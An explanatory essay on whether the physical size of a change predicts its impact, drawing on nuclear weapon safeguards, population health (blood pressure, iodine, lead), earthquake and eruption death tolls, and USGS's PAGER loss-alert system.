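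Coded locks stop people who are willing to act but have no authority, because turning the key does nothing without the right code. As early as 1959, according to the National Security Archive, a Sandia study examined ways to protect the arming switch on bombers from mistakes, sabotage and "impulsive or psychotic actions". The Air Force planned to put the switch under lock and key. Other ideas included a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm, and arming the bomb by remote control.

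A crash is a different problem because it can have the same physical effects as a deliberate release. At Goldsboro, the bomber's break-up pulled the pins that a normal release would have pulled, so the same event defeated several safety devices that looked independent. One solution is to require a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. If a switch closes only after a particular sequence of 24 pulses, each long or short, a random sequence has a 1 in 16.8 million chance (1 / 2²⁴) of closing it. A stray wire could close a simple switch that responds to any current.

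NORAD applied a similar idea after June 1980. A single wrong digit could have turned its line tests into an attack warning, so it replaced them with ordinary communications messages that had no space for a number of missiles. This made the same fault much less likely to produce a false warning. NORAD had also been unable to see what it was sending to the other command posts, so it added a display that showed this. In response to the 1979 alarm, it built a separate $16 million test centre so that nobody would need to run simulated attacks on the live computers. The centre began work in September 1980.

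These safeguards make a mistaken launch harder, but they can also delay an intended one. In 1959 General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command, wanted a balance between safety and quick reaction. He also wanted to get rid of the cords that pulled out the bombs' safety pins, because he thought the cords were awkward in operation. Those cords pulled the pins at Goldsboro two years later.

By the end of the 1960s, officials had limited the acceptable chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million per year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's reviewers found that they could not predict when some accidents would cause an explosion, or even calculate how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials pointed out that no accidental nuclear explosion had happened yet, and settled for more studies and gradual improvements. The lack of an explosion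 was weak reassurance because there had been so few accidents as severe as Goldsboro.

### Is it the key that matters, or the chain?

Some people would object that the impact belongs to the whole system rather than to the key. Turning a key launches a missile only because thousands of people built the missile, a president gave an order and another crew agreed. Hart and Goldwater reason similarly when they point to the steps between a false warning and a war. Their figures for 1979 and the first half of 1980 show how many alarms stopped at an early step.

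| Stage of response | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Conferences about a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences, which brought in more senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack conferences, which would have brought in the president | 0 |

The objection is right that the key has no impact on its own, as the training console demonstrates. But a single link can still decide the outcome. Suppose we write 1 for each condition that holds and 0 for each that doesn't:

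launch = valid order × first crew's vote × second crew's vote × working missile

The first crew's vote changes the result from 0 to 1 only if every other condition is 1. The same is true of the order and of the second crew's vote, so each of them can make the whole difference between peace and war. We can credit each with the whole difference when we compare what happens with and without that particular action, which is what a baseline is for. It would be double counting if we were dividing the war into shares, one for each link.

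Usually nobody knows in advance whether the other conditions will hold. If they hold with probability *q*, the expected damage from one link failing is *q* times the damage of the war. In June 1980 the faulty chip set off an alert, but *q* was small because the sensors contradicted it. The first bomb at Goldsboro had already gone through most of its arming sequence, so a fault in the last switch would have been far more dangerous. Sagan's argument can be read as a warning that *q* changes with circumstances. A 46-cent chip that fails in a calm week may only put some bomber crews on alert, while the same failure during a crisis could have a much larger effect.

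Designers can also raise *q* by removing links. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter in the 1980s because it feared that an American attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, the system could act under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with those leaders. A few officers in a bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. This left far fewer people between the signal of an attack and a launch.

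## When does a small change in the bodies of a whole population matter?

A small change can matter when it happens to many people, even if it does little to any one of them. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, made the best-known case for this in "Sick individuals and sick populations" (1985). He argued that slightly reducing everyone's risk can prevent more disease than treating the few people at high risk.

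### Rose's argument

Doctors usually ask why one person fell ill and another didn't. Rose wanted them to also ask why one population has so much more of a disease than another, because the answers can differ. He pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparing patients with healthy people would suggest that lung cancer was genetic, because both groups would smoke the same amount.

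Even where only some people smoke, smoking is a poor predictor of which individuals will die of lung cancer. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001) describes a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths. Most smokers don't die of lung cancer, but 95% of the lung cancer deaths in the study were among smokers, so without smoking there would have been very few.

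The number of cases in a group is the number of people in it multiplied by their average risk, so a large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk. Rose gave the example of Down's syndrome. The risk was 0.7 per thousand births for mothers under 30 and 34.6 per thousand for the oldest mothers, about fifty times as high. But because mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies, they had 51% of the babies with the condition, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13%.

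Heart attacks showed a similar pattern in a British prevention trial that Rose had worked on. Among men with both early signs of heart disease and other risk factors, 22% had a heart attack within five years, compared with 4% of all the men. But this group made up only 2% of the men, and 88% of the heart attacks occurred among the rest, so even a perfect treatment for the group would have prevented only about one heart attack in eight.

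Rose's conclusion depends on how many of the cases come from the high-risk group. Imagine a town of 10,000 people in which 1,000 have a 10% risk of some disease and the other 9,000 have a 2% risk. The high-risk group will have 100 cases and everyone else 180. A measure that cuts everyone's risk by a tenth prevents 28 cases, slightly more than the 25 prevented by a drug that cuts the high-risk group's risk by a quarter. If the risks are instead 50% and 0.1%, almost all the cases are in the high-risk group, and the drug prevents 125 cases while the general measure prevents 51. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, which compares ways of reducing smoking, also says that targeting a high-risk group can be more efficient when many of the cases arise in that group.

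### Two millimetres of mercury

The standard example of a small shift is a change in blood pressure. Doctors report blood pressure as two numbers in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The systolic pressure is the peak as the heart contracts, and the diastolic pressure is the low point between beats.

Suppose systolic pressure in a population follows a bell curve with an average of 125 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. A common threshold for high blood pressure is 140, which is one standard deviation above the average, so 15.9% of people exceed it. If everyone's pressure falls by 2, the threshold is 17 / 15 = 1.13 standard deviations above the new average, and only 12.9% exceed it. The number of people with high blood pressure falls by 19%, or about 30,000 in a population of a million.

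A 2 mmHg drop in blood pressure is a tiny physical change. A resting heart pumps about five litres of blood a minute, and pumping it against 2 mmHg less pressure saves about a fiftieth of a watt, or less than half a kilocalorie a day. Nobody would notice the drop, and a person's blood pressure varies by much more than this between morning and evening.

If the number of people above a blood pressure cutoff falls by 19%, disease does not necessarily fall by 19%. Someone whose blood pressure drops from 141 to 139 has crossed the cutoff, but may have gained no more than someone who drops from 131 to 129. To find the effect on health, we need evidence about strokes and heart attacks.

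*Implications of small reductions in diastolic blood pressure for primary prevention* (Cook and colleagues, 1995) estimated the effects of a 2 mmHg fall in average diastolic pressure among white Americans aged 35 to 64. It combined two large American surveys with earlier results on how risk varies with pressure. High blood pressure would become 17% less common, close to the systolic example above. The risk of coronary heart disease would fall by 6% and the risk of stroke (including temporary strokes) by 15%.

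They then compared this population-wide shift of 2 mmHg with medically treating everyone above a certain diastolic pressure. The shift would prevent more coronary disease than treating everyone at 95 mmHg or higher, and 84% as much as treating everyone at 90 or higher. It would prevent 93% as many strokes as treating everyone at 95 or higher, and 69% as many as treating everyone at 90 or higher. Treatment therefore did better in three of the four comparisons, but not by much, considering that 2 mmHg is far less than a patient would hope for from treatment. Combining the two would prevent more disease than either alone.

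Cook and colleagues estimated these figures with a model. Randomised trials, which test the effect of lowering people's blood pressure, give stronger evidence. In *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (2021), the Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues) pooled the individual records of 344,716 people from 48 trials of blood pressure drugs. Over about four years, 12.3% of them had a stroke, a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event. Each 5 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure cut the risk of such an event by about 10%.

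The benefit was proportional to the reduction in pressure, with no reliable sign that it depended on a person's starting pressure, even among people who started below 120 mmHg. This supports Rose, because it suggests that people with ordinary blood pressure gain from a reduction too. If the same proportion holds for smaller changes, a 2 mmHg reduction would cut the risk by about 4% (1 − 0.9^(2/5)). This estimate also extrapolates from participants who were 65 years old on average and lowered their pressure with drugs, whereas a population-wide policy would more likely change what people of all ages eat.

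### Four grams of iodine

The thyroid gland needs iodine to make a hormone that regulates the body's metabolism. An adult needs about 150 micrograms a day, or about 4 grams over 75 years, which is less than the weight of a teaspoon of salt. Without enough iodine, the thyroid swells into a goitre. If a woman lacks iodine early in pregnancy, her child can suffer permanent brain damage.

Iodine was scarce in the soil and water of some parts of the United States, such as the area around the Great Lakes, and plentiful in others. In 1924 salt companies began selling iodised salt across the country. *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2013) used this as a natural experiment. If iodine improved mental ability, people born after 1924 should have done better than those born earlier, but only where iodine had been scarce.

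Feyrer, Politi and Weil identified regions with little iodine from the number of goitres that army doctors had recorded among First World War recruits in 151 regions. To compare mental ability, they used records of about two million men who joined the army during the Second World War. The army had tested these men, but nearly all the scores were missing from the surviving records, so the researchers looked at which men went to the Army Air Forces. For much of the war, the Air Forces had priority for recruits with high scores. In the regions with the least iodine, men born after iodisation were 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points more likely to go to the Air Forces.

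Feyrer and colleagues inferred from these army assignments that iodised salt raised IQ by about one standard deviation, or 15 points, in the quarter of the population that had been most deficient. This is a lot to infer from where the army sent people, but one detail supports it. The advantage appears for men born in 1925 and 1926 but not for those born in 1927, who joined after the Air Forces had lost their first choice of recruits. However, Feyrer and colleagues found no effect on how much education people received, which they admit is surprising.

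Another study, *When It Rains It Pours* by Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, compared people whose mothers had access to iodised salt during pregnancy with slightly older people, in states with more and less iodine deficiency. They estimate that iodine raised incomes by 11%, largely through changes in the work and earnings of young women. The army study covered only men, so the two results are compatible but don't directly confirm each other.

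Iodised salt also killed people. When someone has lacked iodine for many years, a sudden supply can make the thyroid produce too much hormone, which can be fatal. Feyrer and colleagues estimate that this caused at least 10,000 deaths between 1925 and 1942. Among people aged 65 to 74, the death rate from this kind of thyroid disease more than tripled between 1921 and 1926. The same small amount of salt could protect an unborn child's brain or endanger an older person, depending on the state of their bodies.

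### Lead in the blood

Lead damages the developing brain, and for decades American cars spread it widely by burning leaded petrol. Roughly three quarters of American children born between 1966 and 1975 had blood lead levels above 15 micrograms per decilitre. A toddler has about a litre of blood, so that level amounts to about 150 micrograms of lead, the same weight as the iodine an adult needs each day.

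McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how many IQ points Americans alive in 2015 had lost in total because of childhood lead exposure. They used blood tests of 11,616 young children from a national survey between 1976 and 2016. No comparable tests exist for earlier years, so they inferred children's blood lead levels in those years from how much leaded petrol Americans had used. They then applied an existing estimate of how many IQ points a child loses at each blood lead level, and added up the losses.

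The loss totaled 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, at 5.9 points each. In a follow-up, the same researchers concluded that the generation born between 1965 and 1980 would also have suffered the greatest losses in mental health, according to Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024).

A loss of 2.6 IQ points would be hard to detect in one person, but across a population it would noticeably increase the number of people with very low scores. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70, a common criterion for intellectual disability. If everyone lost 2.6 points, about 3.4% would score below 70, an increase of nearly half. Some people actually lost much more than others, so this calculation only illustrates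 how a small shift in the average affects the extremes.

### Eighty grams of new cells a day

Much larger changes happen in everyone's body without any noticeable effect. Sender and Milo (2021), in *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body*, combined data on the number, mass and lifespan of all the major cell types. They estimate that a person replaces about 330 billion cells a day, with a total mass of 80 ± 20 grams. Nearly 90% of these are blood cells, but blood cells are light, and cells lining the gut make up about 40% of the mass.

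The journalist Mark Fischetti reported in *Scientific American* that the body replaces about 1% of its cells each day, and that within 80 to 100 days the number replaced equals the number in the whole body. The cells replaced each day weigh more than half a million times the daily requirement of iodine. Over 75 years, they add up to more than two tonnes, compared with four grams of iodine.

Replacing old red blood cells has so little effect because each new cell does the same job as the one it replaces. The turnover therefore leaves the body much as it was the day before. But a person whose body stopped making blood cells would soon die, so whether the turnover counts as important depends on whether we compare it with the body as it was yesterday or with no replacement at all.

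A very small change in the body can be fatal. A blood clot three millimetres wide and a centimetre long weighs less than a tenth of a gram, about a thousandth of the mass of cells the body replaces in a day. If it blocks an artery that feeds the heart or the brain, it can kill within hours. Blood flow has thresholds, so a clot that only narrowed the same artery might do no lasting harm.

### How little each person gains

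Rose himself noted that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. He called this difficulty with his proposal the prevention paradox. In the comparison groups of the pooled trials, about 32 in every 1,000 people without previous cardiovascular disease had a major event each year. Cutting that by 4% would prevent a little over one event per 1,000 people per year, so nearly all of them would have had the same outcome that year without the measure.

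This makes such measures hard to promote. Rose thought that people mostly act for substantial and immediate rewards, and *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* connects the paradox to weak public support. But the benefit isn't necessarily small. A small drop in blood pressure gives each person a small chance of avoiding a stroke altogether, which is a very large benefit. A million people like those in the trials would have over a thousand fewer major events a year, though nobody could tell who had avoided one.

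Lead is different because the model estimates some loss for almost every child, and the total of 824 million IQ points consists mostly of small losses. Whether many small losses can together be as bad as a few terrible ones is a question about value, which we can't answer by adding up the points.

A more serious problem with small benefits is that small harms can cancel them. Rose's example was a trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year, which is about the same as the benefit calculated above for 2 mmHg. *Combating Disease Mongering*, an article on the overselling of medical treatment, complains that people have accepted Rose's argument but forgotten his warnings about exposing everyone to side effects.

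Rose's answer was to distinguish between removing something harmful and adding something meant to protect. He thought we could presume that stopping smoking or cleaning the air was safe, but that anyone proposing a mass drug treatment had to provide good evidence of its safety. Removing lead from petrol clearly belongs in the first category. Iodised salt is harder to classify, because it restores a nutrient that people in other regions already got from their food and water, yet it caused thousands of deaths among people whose bodies had adapted to its absence.

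### How certain are the estimates?

The effect of a change that reached almost everyone is hard to establish. Rose's point about universal smoking also applies to lead. McFarland and colleagues estimate that practically every American child born between 1966 and 1975 had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre, the official level of concern in 2015. Researchers can't compare these children with unexposed children of the same age and country, because there were hardly any. They have to compare more exposed children with less exposed ones, who may also differ in other ways, such as family income.

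The evidence is strongest for blood pressure, because researchers assigned people to treatment at random in the trials. For iodine, comparing regions and birth years rules out many other explanations, but the test scores are inferred. The lead total is the least certain of the three, since it depends on the estimated blood levels before 1976 and the assumed loss at each level. McFarland and colleagues report it as 824,097,690 points, which is far more precise than their method allows.

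This uncertainty affects the estimated size of the impact more than whether there was one. If lead did only half the assumed damage at each level, the loss would still be 412 million points, or 1.3 per person. Animal experiments also provide evidence that lead harms the brain, and they don't share the weaknesses of comparisons between children.

### What an average can hide

A small average change may consist of large changes in some people. If a quarter of Americans gained 15 IQ points from iodine and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be less than 4 points, and anyone who saw only the average would conclude that iodine had a modest effect on everybody. Lead lowered IQ by 2.6 points on average, but by about 7.4 points in children with the highest levels.

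Describing the iodine and lead cases only as small shifts in an average can be misleading, because they partly involve large changes in some people's lives. Physical size is still a poor guide to impact, since the quantities of iodine and lead were minute even in the worst affected people. If the benefit of prevention goes to a few people, it may be better to find and treat them than to treat everyone.

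Doctors can't always identify the people who would benefit most. The pooled blood pressure trials found no clear difference in benefit by starting pressure or previous disease, although Adler and colleagues warn that two characteristics are often too few to identify distinct groups. *The High-benefit Approach* (2025) points out that the people at highest risk are not always the ones who benefit from treatment, so doctors who select patients by risk may select the wrong ones.

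Doctors in the 1920s could see who had a goitre, but iodine brought the greatest benefit to unborn children in the first months of pregnancy. The campaign for iodised salt aimed to get rid of goitres, and it isn't clear that anyone running it suspected a link with intelligence. Health officials in Michigan had asked for iodised salt only in their own state. The manufacturers decided that keeping Michigan's salt separate would cost too much, so they sold iodised salt to everyone.

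## When do large changes matter little, and when is size a fair guide?

Iodine and lead had large effects in tiny amounts because they reached almost everyone. Some enormous changes have little effect because they reach hardly anyone, or only people who are well protected. Natural hazards are useful for studying this because instruments measure the size of an earthquake or eruption, while officials and aid workers separately count the dead.

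### Magnitude and intensity

An earthquake has one *magnitude*, which is its size at the source, but many *intensities*, because intensity is the strength of the shaking at a particular place. Seismologists have traditionally judged intensity from what people felt and what broke.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) monitors earthquakes worldwide. USGS's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity* gives the standard calculation of magnitude. It starts from the seismic moment, *M*₀, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that slipped and the distance it slipped. The magnitude is then:

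magnitude = ⅔ × (log₁₀ *M*₀ − 9.1)

If the magnitude rises by one, the moment rises by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. The energy released grows at about the same rate, so we can compare two earthquakes with a simple formula:

energy ratio = 10^(1.5 × difference in magnitude)

The intensity of an earthquake's shaking depends on much more than its magnitude. The Northridge earthquake in California (magnitude 6.7) shook a wider area more strongly than the slightly larger Nisqually earthquake in Washington state (6.8), because Northridge began 5 to 18 kilometres underground and Nisqually began about 50 kilometres down. The type of ground also affects the shaking. During California's Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989, three instruments stood at about the same distance from the source, and the one on soft mud shook the most and the one on bedrock the least.

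### Large events with few deaths

In July 2025 an earthquake struck off the coast of Kamchatka, a thinly populated peninsula in Russia's far east. In *Rapid characterization of the 2025 Mw 8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake*, Yin, Allstadt and colleagues (2026) rank it as the sixth largest earthquake recorded by instruments. By a rough USGS formula, it radiated about 8 × 10¹⁷ joules, about the energy of 650 of the 300-kiloton warheads discussed earlier.

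The 2025 Kamchatka earthquake killed nobody directly. Chebrov, Matveenko and colleagues (2026), in *The July 29, 2025 Kamchatka Earthquake, MW 8.9*, report no casualties or serious destruction from the shaking or the tsunami. This slightly understates the harm, since the British Geological Survey's *Kamchatka* mentions several injuries, and the tsunami flooded a port and a fish-processing plant.

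A month later an earthquake of magnitude 6.0 struck eastern Afghanistan just before midnight. According to aid agencies' updates collected in ReliefWeb's *Afghanistan* (2025), the authorities reported 2,205 deaths within days, and assessment teams later verified 1,992 in 134 of the 411 hardest-hit villages. The teams hadn't assessed the other villages, so the full toll may be higher.

The magnitudes differ by 2.8, so the Kamchatka earthquake released about 16,000 times as much energy (10^4.2). Agencies put Kamchatka's magnitude between 8.7 and 8.9, which gives ratios from 11,000 to 22,000.

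Distance from the fault doesn't fully explain the difference in deaths. The Kamchatka fault lay under the sea and the Afghan one only about ten kilometres beneath the villages, but some people in Kamchatka's region felt similar shaking. The hardest-hit Afghan villages had an intensity of 7 to 8 on the scale used there. Severo-Kurilsk, a town of about 2,500 people on an island south of the peninsula, had at least 7 to 8 on a similar Russian scale. In the Afghan villages that the teams assessed, about 3.6% of the 56,000 people affected died. At that rate, Severo-Kurilsk would have lost about 90 people.

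Buildings account for much of the difference. Most of the buildings that inspectors surveyed in the Kamchatka region had only slight damage. The Afghan houses that collapsed were mainly mudbrick or adobe, according to the United Nations University. The Mountain Research Initiative points out that rural Afghans build with earth, stone and raw timber because they can't afford anything sturdier. The United Nations University adds that most people were indoors and asleep, and that landslides buried villages and blocked the roads.

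The earthquakes in Chile and Haiti in early 2010 show a similar contrast. Chile's had a magnitude of 8.8 and released about 500 times as much energy as Haiti's, which had a magnitude of 7.0. USGS's *PAGER* (2010) puts the deaths in Chile at 486. Haiti's toll is uncertain. The government's figure was 316,000 and some estimates are well under 100,000, but even 50,000 would be about a hundred times Chile's toll. Chile had the larger financial loss, roughly 30 billion dollars compared with 8 billion in Haiti, but Haiti's loss was more than its entire economy produced in a year.

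The size of a volcanic eruption can also be a poor guide to how many people it kills. The largest eruption of the twentieth century, at Novarupta in Alaska in 1912, released about 13 cubic kilometres of magma and caused no recorded deaths. Nevado del Ruiz, in Colombia, released roughly a thousandth as much in 1985 and killed about 23,000 people. Its hot debris melted part of the summit ice, and the meltwater picked up soil and rock on its way down. The mudflow reached the town of Armero more than two hours later and buried most of it. Scientists had already drawn a map that showed Armero in danger, but nobody had evacuated the town.

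| Larger event | Deaths | Smaller event | Deaths | Approximate ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamchatka, 2025 (8.8) | None directly | Eastern Afghanistan, 2025 (6.0) | About 2,000 or more | 16,000 (energy) |
| Chile, 2010 (8.8) | 486 | Haiti, 2010 (7.0) | Tens or hundreds of thousands | 500 (energy) |
| Novarupta, 1912 | None recorded | Nevado del Ruiz, 1985 | About 23,000 | 1,000 (erupted mass) |

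These hand-picked pairs prove only that deaths can be out of proportion to size, not that they usually are. Two magnitude 9.1 earthquakes, in the Indian Ocean in 2004 and off Japan in 2011, killed more than 280,000 and more than 15,000 people respectively, mostly through their tsunamis. In Scientific American's *Why the Russian Earthquake Didn’t Cause a Huge Tsunami* (2025), the seismologist Judith Hubbard explains that both were much larger than the Kamchatka earthquake and could push far more water across the ocean. They were 0.3 higher in magnitude, which means they released nearly three times the energy.

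Deaths are also only part of an event's impact. Ash from Novarupta buried fishing grounds and permanently drove people out of nearby villages.

### Why a large change can do little harm

Large changes most often matter little because nobody is within reach. The Kamchatka tsunami rose more than 15 metres on the peninsula's southern coast, where it did no damage, because hardly anyone lives there and the few lighthouses and weather stations stand on high ground. This protection can disappear as people move or take up new activities. If Novarupta erupted in the same way today, its ash would ground aircraft across much of the North Pacific.

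Distance can protect people from events of almost any size. On 9 October 2022, telescopes recorded the brightest gamma-ray burst ever seen, probably from a collapsing star about two billion light years away. If it had shone equally in all directions, it would have released around 10⁴⁸ joules, thousands of times what the Sun will emit in its whole life. It shone in a narrow beam, so the true total was much lower. At Earth, only about 0.0002 joules reached each square metre facing the burst. Over the whole planet, that adds up to roughly the energy in 800 litres of petrol.

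The energy that reached Earth from the burst was still enough to disturb the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. Radio receivers on the ground and a satellite detected the effect, but it harmed nobody. A similar burst a million times closer and pointed at us would deliver a trillion times as much energy to each square metre and could badly damage the ozone layer.

The unreachable stars mentioned at the start, an example from Alex Turner (who writes online as TurnTrout), are the extreme case of distance. Such stars almost certainly exist. The universe is expanding, and a galaxy now more than about 17 billion light years away is receding so fast that light leaving it today will never reach us. Turner's example assumes that the stars have no inhabitants, because a change to them would presumably matter a great deal to anyone living there. If a beautiful arrangement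 of stars is valuable even when nobody sees it, changing it could also be a loss, but the loss would be of beauty, which the stars' mass doesn't measure.

Turner concludes that a physical difference is necessary but not sufficient for an event to feel impactful. This seems right for events, although people can also feel the impact of news about something that happened long ago.

Other large changes do little harm because they are soon undone. The ionosphere recovered from the gamma-ray burst within minutes. In Canada's Bay of Fundy, each tide brings in more than 100 billion tonnes of water and takes it out again about six hours later, and the harbours are built for this. A permanent rise of one metre would add much less water than a single tide does, but it would be a disaster for some towns around the bay.

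A large loss may also matter little if something else takes over the job. When a large power station fails without warning, customers seldom notice, because other generators increase their output. This works only while there is enough reserve. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, Great Britain's grid lost more generation than its reserve could replace, and automatic switches cut off about a million customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

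Finally, a large change may affect only details that have no effect on anything we care about. A room of 50 cubic metres contains about 10²⁷ air molecules, which move at hundreds of metres per second, so a list of their positions changes completely from one moment to the next. But the air pressure hardly varies, because the molecules' separate motions average out. For *N* independent molecules, the typical relative variation is about 1/√*N*, which here is three parts in a hundred trillion.

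According to satellite positioning data reported by Chebrov and colleagues, the Kamchatka earthquake moved the ground around the city of Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky more than 60 centimetres to the south-east, and it stayed there. The houses, roads and pipes moved together, so they kept almost the same positions relative to one another. Surveyors need to correct their coordinates, but almost everyone else can ignore the move.

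### Where bigger does mean worse

Size is a much better guide to impact when we compare changes to the same thing. Three very large earthquakes shook Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky in the summer of 2025, all from roughly the same distance. Chebrov and colleagues give each earthquake's magnitude and its intensity in the city.

| Date (2025) | Magnitude | Distance of epicentre | Intensity in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
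| 29 July | 8.9 | 146 km | At least 6–7 |
| 18 September | 7.8 | 143 km | 5–6 |
| 13 September | 7.4 | 122 km | 5 |

The order is what the magnitudes would suggest, but the effect is not proportional to the energy. The July earthquake released about 180 times (10^2.25) as much energy as the one on 13 September, while the intensity in the city was only about one and a half grades higher. Each grade means about 2.5 times the peak ground acceleration in the formula that Chebrov and colleagues use for instruments, so one and a half grades is a factor of about four. A larger earthquake mostly breaks a larger area of fault, and much of its extra energy goes into shaking more places for longer. Magnitude is therefore a better guide to how widely an earthquake will do damage than to how badly it will shake any one town.

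Distance from the epicentre can't always supply the missing information either. In July the instrument nearest the epicentre, 91 kilometres away, recorded only a fifth of the peak acceleration recorded at Severo-Kurilsk, 358 kilometres away. Chebrov and colleagues suggest this was because the fault broke towards the south-west, where the town lies.

A larger dose of a drug usually has a larger effect on the same patient. In the pooled trials of blood pressure drugs, the benefit was proportional to the fall in pressure. But weight is nearly useless for comparing doses of different drugs. An ordinary paracetamol tablet contains 500 milligrams of the drug, while two milligrams of fentanyl can kill an adult who isn't used to opioids.

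How much of the variation in earthquake deaths comes from magnitude, and how much from exposure, buildings and income, depends on which earthquakes we include. Among earthquakes under the same city, magnitude would explain a lot, since little else differs. It would explain much less in a worldwide sample that mixes empty coasts with crowded valleys. Rose's example of a population in which everyone smokes illustrates the same point.

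Comparisons between countries show that wealth matters. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002 and found that richer countries had about as many natural disasters as poorer ones, but fewer deaths from them. He also found fewer deaths in democracies and in countries with better institutions, so income may partly be a sign of other things, such as whether a country enforces its building codes.

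### Forecasting effects instead of size

Of the over 30,000 earthquakes USGS reports each year, about 25 cause significant damage, injuries or deaths. USGS's *PAGER FAQ* explains that neither magnitude nor intensity is enough to judge an earthquake's overall impact, because losses also depend on how many people the shaking reaches and how vulnerable they are. USGS therefore now uses an automated system called PAGER, which estimates losses within about half an hour. Before PAGER, it decided whom to alert from an earthquake's magnitude and location, and relied on the seismologists on duty to judge how bad it might be.

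PAGER first uses the earthquake's magnitude, location and depth to map the likely shaking, with adjustments for soft ground and for any readings or reports that have come in. It then lays this map over a map of population, and counts the people at each level of intensity. Finally it applies death rates that USGS has worked out from past earthquakes in the same country, or in similar countries if there have been too few. In simplified form:

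expected deaths = sum over intensities of (people at that intensity × death rate at that intensity in that country)

As an invented example, suppose an earthquake exposes 20,000 people to shaking of intensity 8 and 100,000 people to intensity 7. In a country of weak houses, where the death rates are 2% and 0.2% respectively, the estimate is 400 + 200 = 600 deaths. If stronger houses make both rates a thousand times lower, the estimate for the same shaking and the same number of people is 0.6 deaths. Magnitude still matters because it helps determine how many people experience each intensity.

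The estimate sets the colour of the alert.

| Alert | Estimated deaths | Estimated losses | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | Under $1 million | None |
| Yellow | 1–99 | $1 million–$100 million | Local or regional |
| Orange | 100–999 | $100 million–$1 billion | National |
| Red | 1,000 or more | $1 billion or more | International |

If the colours for deaths and losses differ, the more serious one applies. Chile's 2010 earthquake would have been orange for deaths but red for losses. The table treats 1,000 deaths as equal to a billion dollars because USGS chose both figures to match the level of response that past earthquakes had needed, and USGS denies that this puts a price on life.

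USGS normally runs PAGER for earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or above, and for smaller ones in the United States. *PAGER 2.0* (Jaiswal, 2026) counts 10,513 alerts between September 2010 and December 2025, of which 10,063 were green and 45 red. So about 96% of the earthquakes large enough to qualify were expected to do little or no harm. Magnitude works well here as a first filter, to exclude the thousands of earthquakes too small to need an estimate, but it is a poor way to rank the rest.

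Jaiswal also gives PAGER an accuracy rate of 95%, mainly for separating harmless earthquakes from serious ones. A system that called every earthquake green would probably score about as well, so a better test is how close the estimates come when people do die. USGS says its model is typically right to within a factor of five to ten, and does better for deadlier earthquakes. An estimate of 1,000 deaths could easily mean 150 or 7,000. That is still useful, since tolls range from none to hundreds of thousands, but much remains unexplained even after accounting for the number of people and their country. For instance, PAGER doesn't account for the time of day an earthquake struck, and it doesn't estimate deaths from tsunamis.

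Weather services have made a similar change. In guidelines published in 2015, the World Meteorological Organization, the UN agency for weather and climate, encouraged them to forecast the weather's effects as well as the weather itself. A warning of 90-kilometre-an-hour winds leaves people to work out the consequences. A forecaster who expects that wind to bring down trees and close a particular bridge can say so, and can give a stronger warning in summer, when trees in full leaf catch more wind.

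Forecasting a change's effects takes more time and information than estimating its size, so size is sometimes all there is to base a warning on. The tsunami scientist Diego Melgar told Scientific American that the first tsunami warnings depend only on the estimated size and location of the earthquake. Scientists need another hour or two to learn how the sea floor moved and where the waves will concentrate. In July 2025, Japan evacuated millions of people from its coast, and the waves were little more than four feet high. The evacuation was probably still the right decision, because many people could have died if Japan had waited for a better forecast and the waves had been larger.

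In Kamchatka, a very rough measurement of size was enough to justify a tsunami warning. Five minutes after the shaking began, the duty seismologists estimated a magnitude of 7.0. The final figure on the same scale was 8.2, and a different scale later gave 8.9. Under their rules, any offshore earthquake of at least 7.0 counts as capable of causing a tsunami, so they sent the warning, and the people of Severo-Kurilsk had time to climb into the hills.

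### A rule for using size

We can put the condition for trusting size in the notation used earlier, where the effect of a change *c* in surroundings *s* is *f*(*c*, *s*). If the response is smooth and the change is not too large, the effect is roughly proportional to the change:

*f*(*c*, *s*) ≈ *k*(*s*) × *c*

Here *k* stands for how sensitive the surroundings are. If two changes happen in the same surroundings, *k* is the same for both, and a change twice as large has about twice the effect. Where the response is smooth but not proportional, as with the shaking in Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky, the larger change still has the larger effect. Near a threshold, even that may not hold. If the surroundings differ, we also have to compare the two values of *k*, which can differ by more than the sizes do. Even if Haiti's earthquake killed only 50,000 people, it killed at least 50,000 times as many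 per joule as Chile's.

Size is a fair guide to impact when the system receiving the change stays the same and responds smoothly. Similar changes in the same place can still have very different effects. In 1952 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake broke nearly the same stretch of fault off Kamchatka as the 2025 earthquake, and its tsunami destroyed Severo-Kurilsk and killed more than two thousand people. Chebrov and colleagues find the two earthquakes and their waves strikingly similar, and credit the lack of deaths in 2025 partly to where the highest waves happened to land and partly to the warning service.

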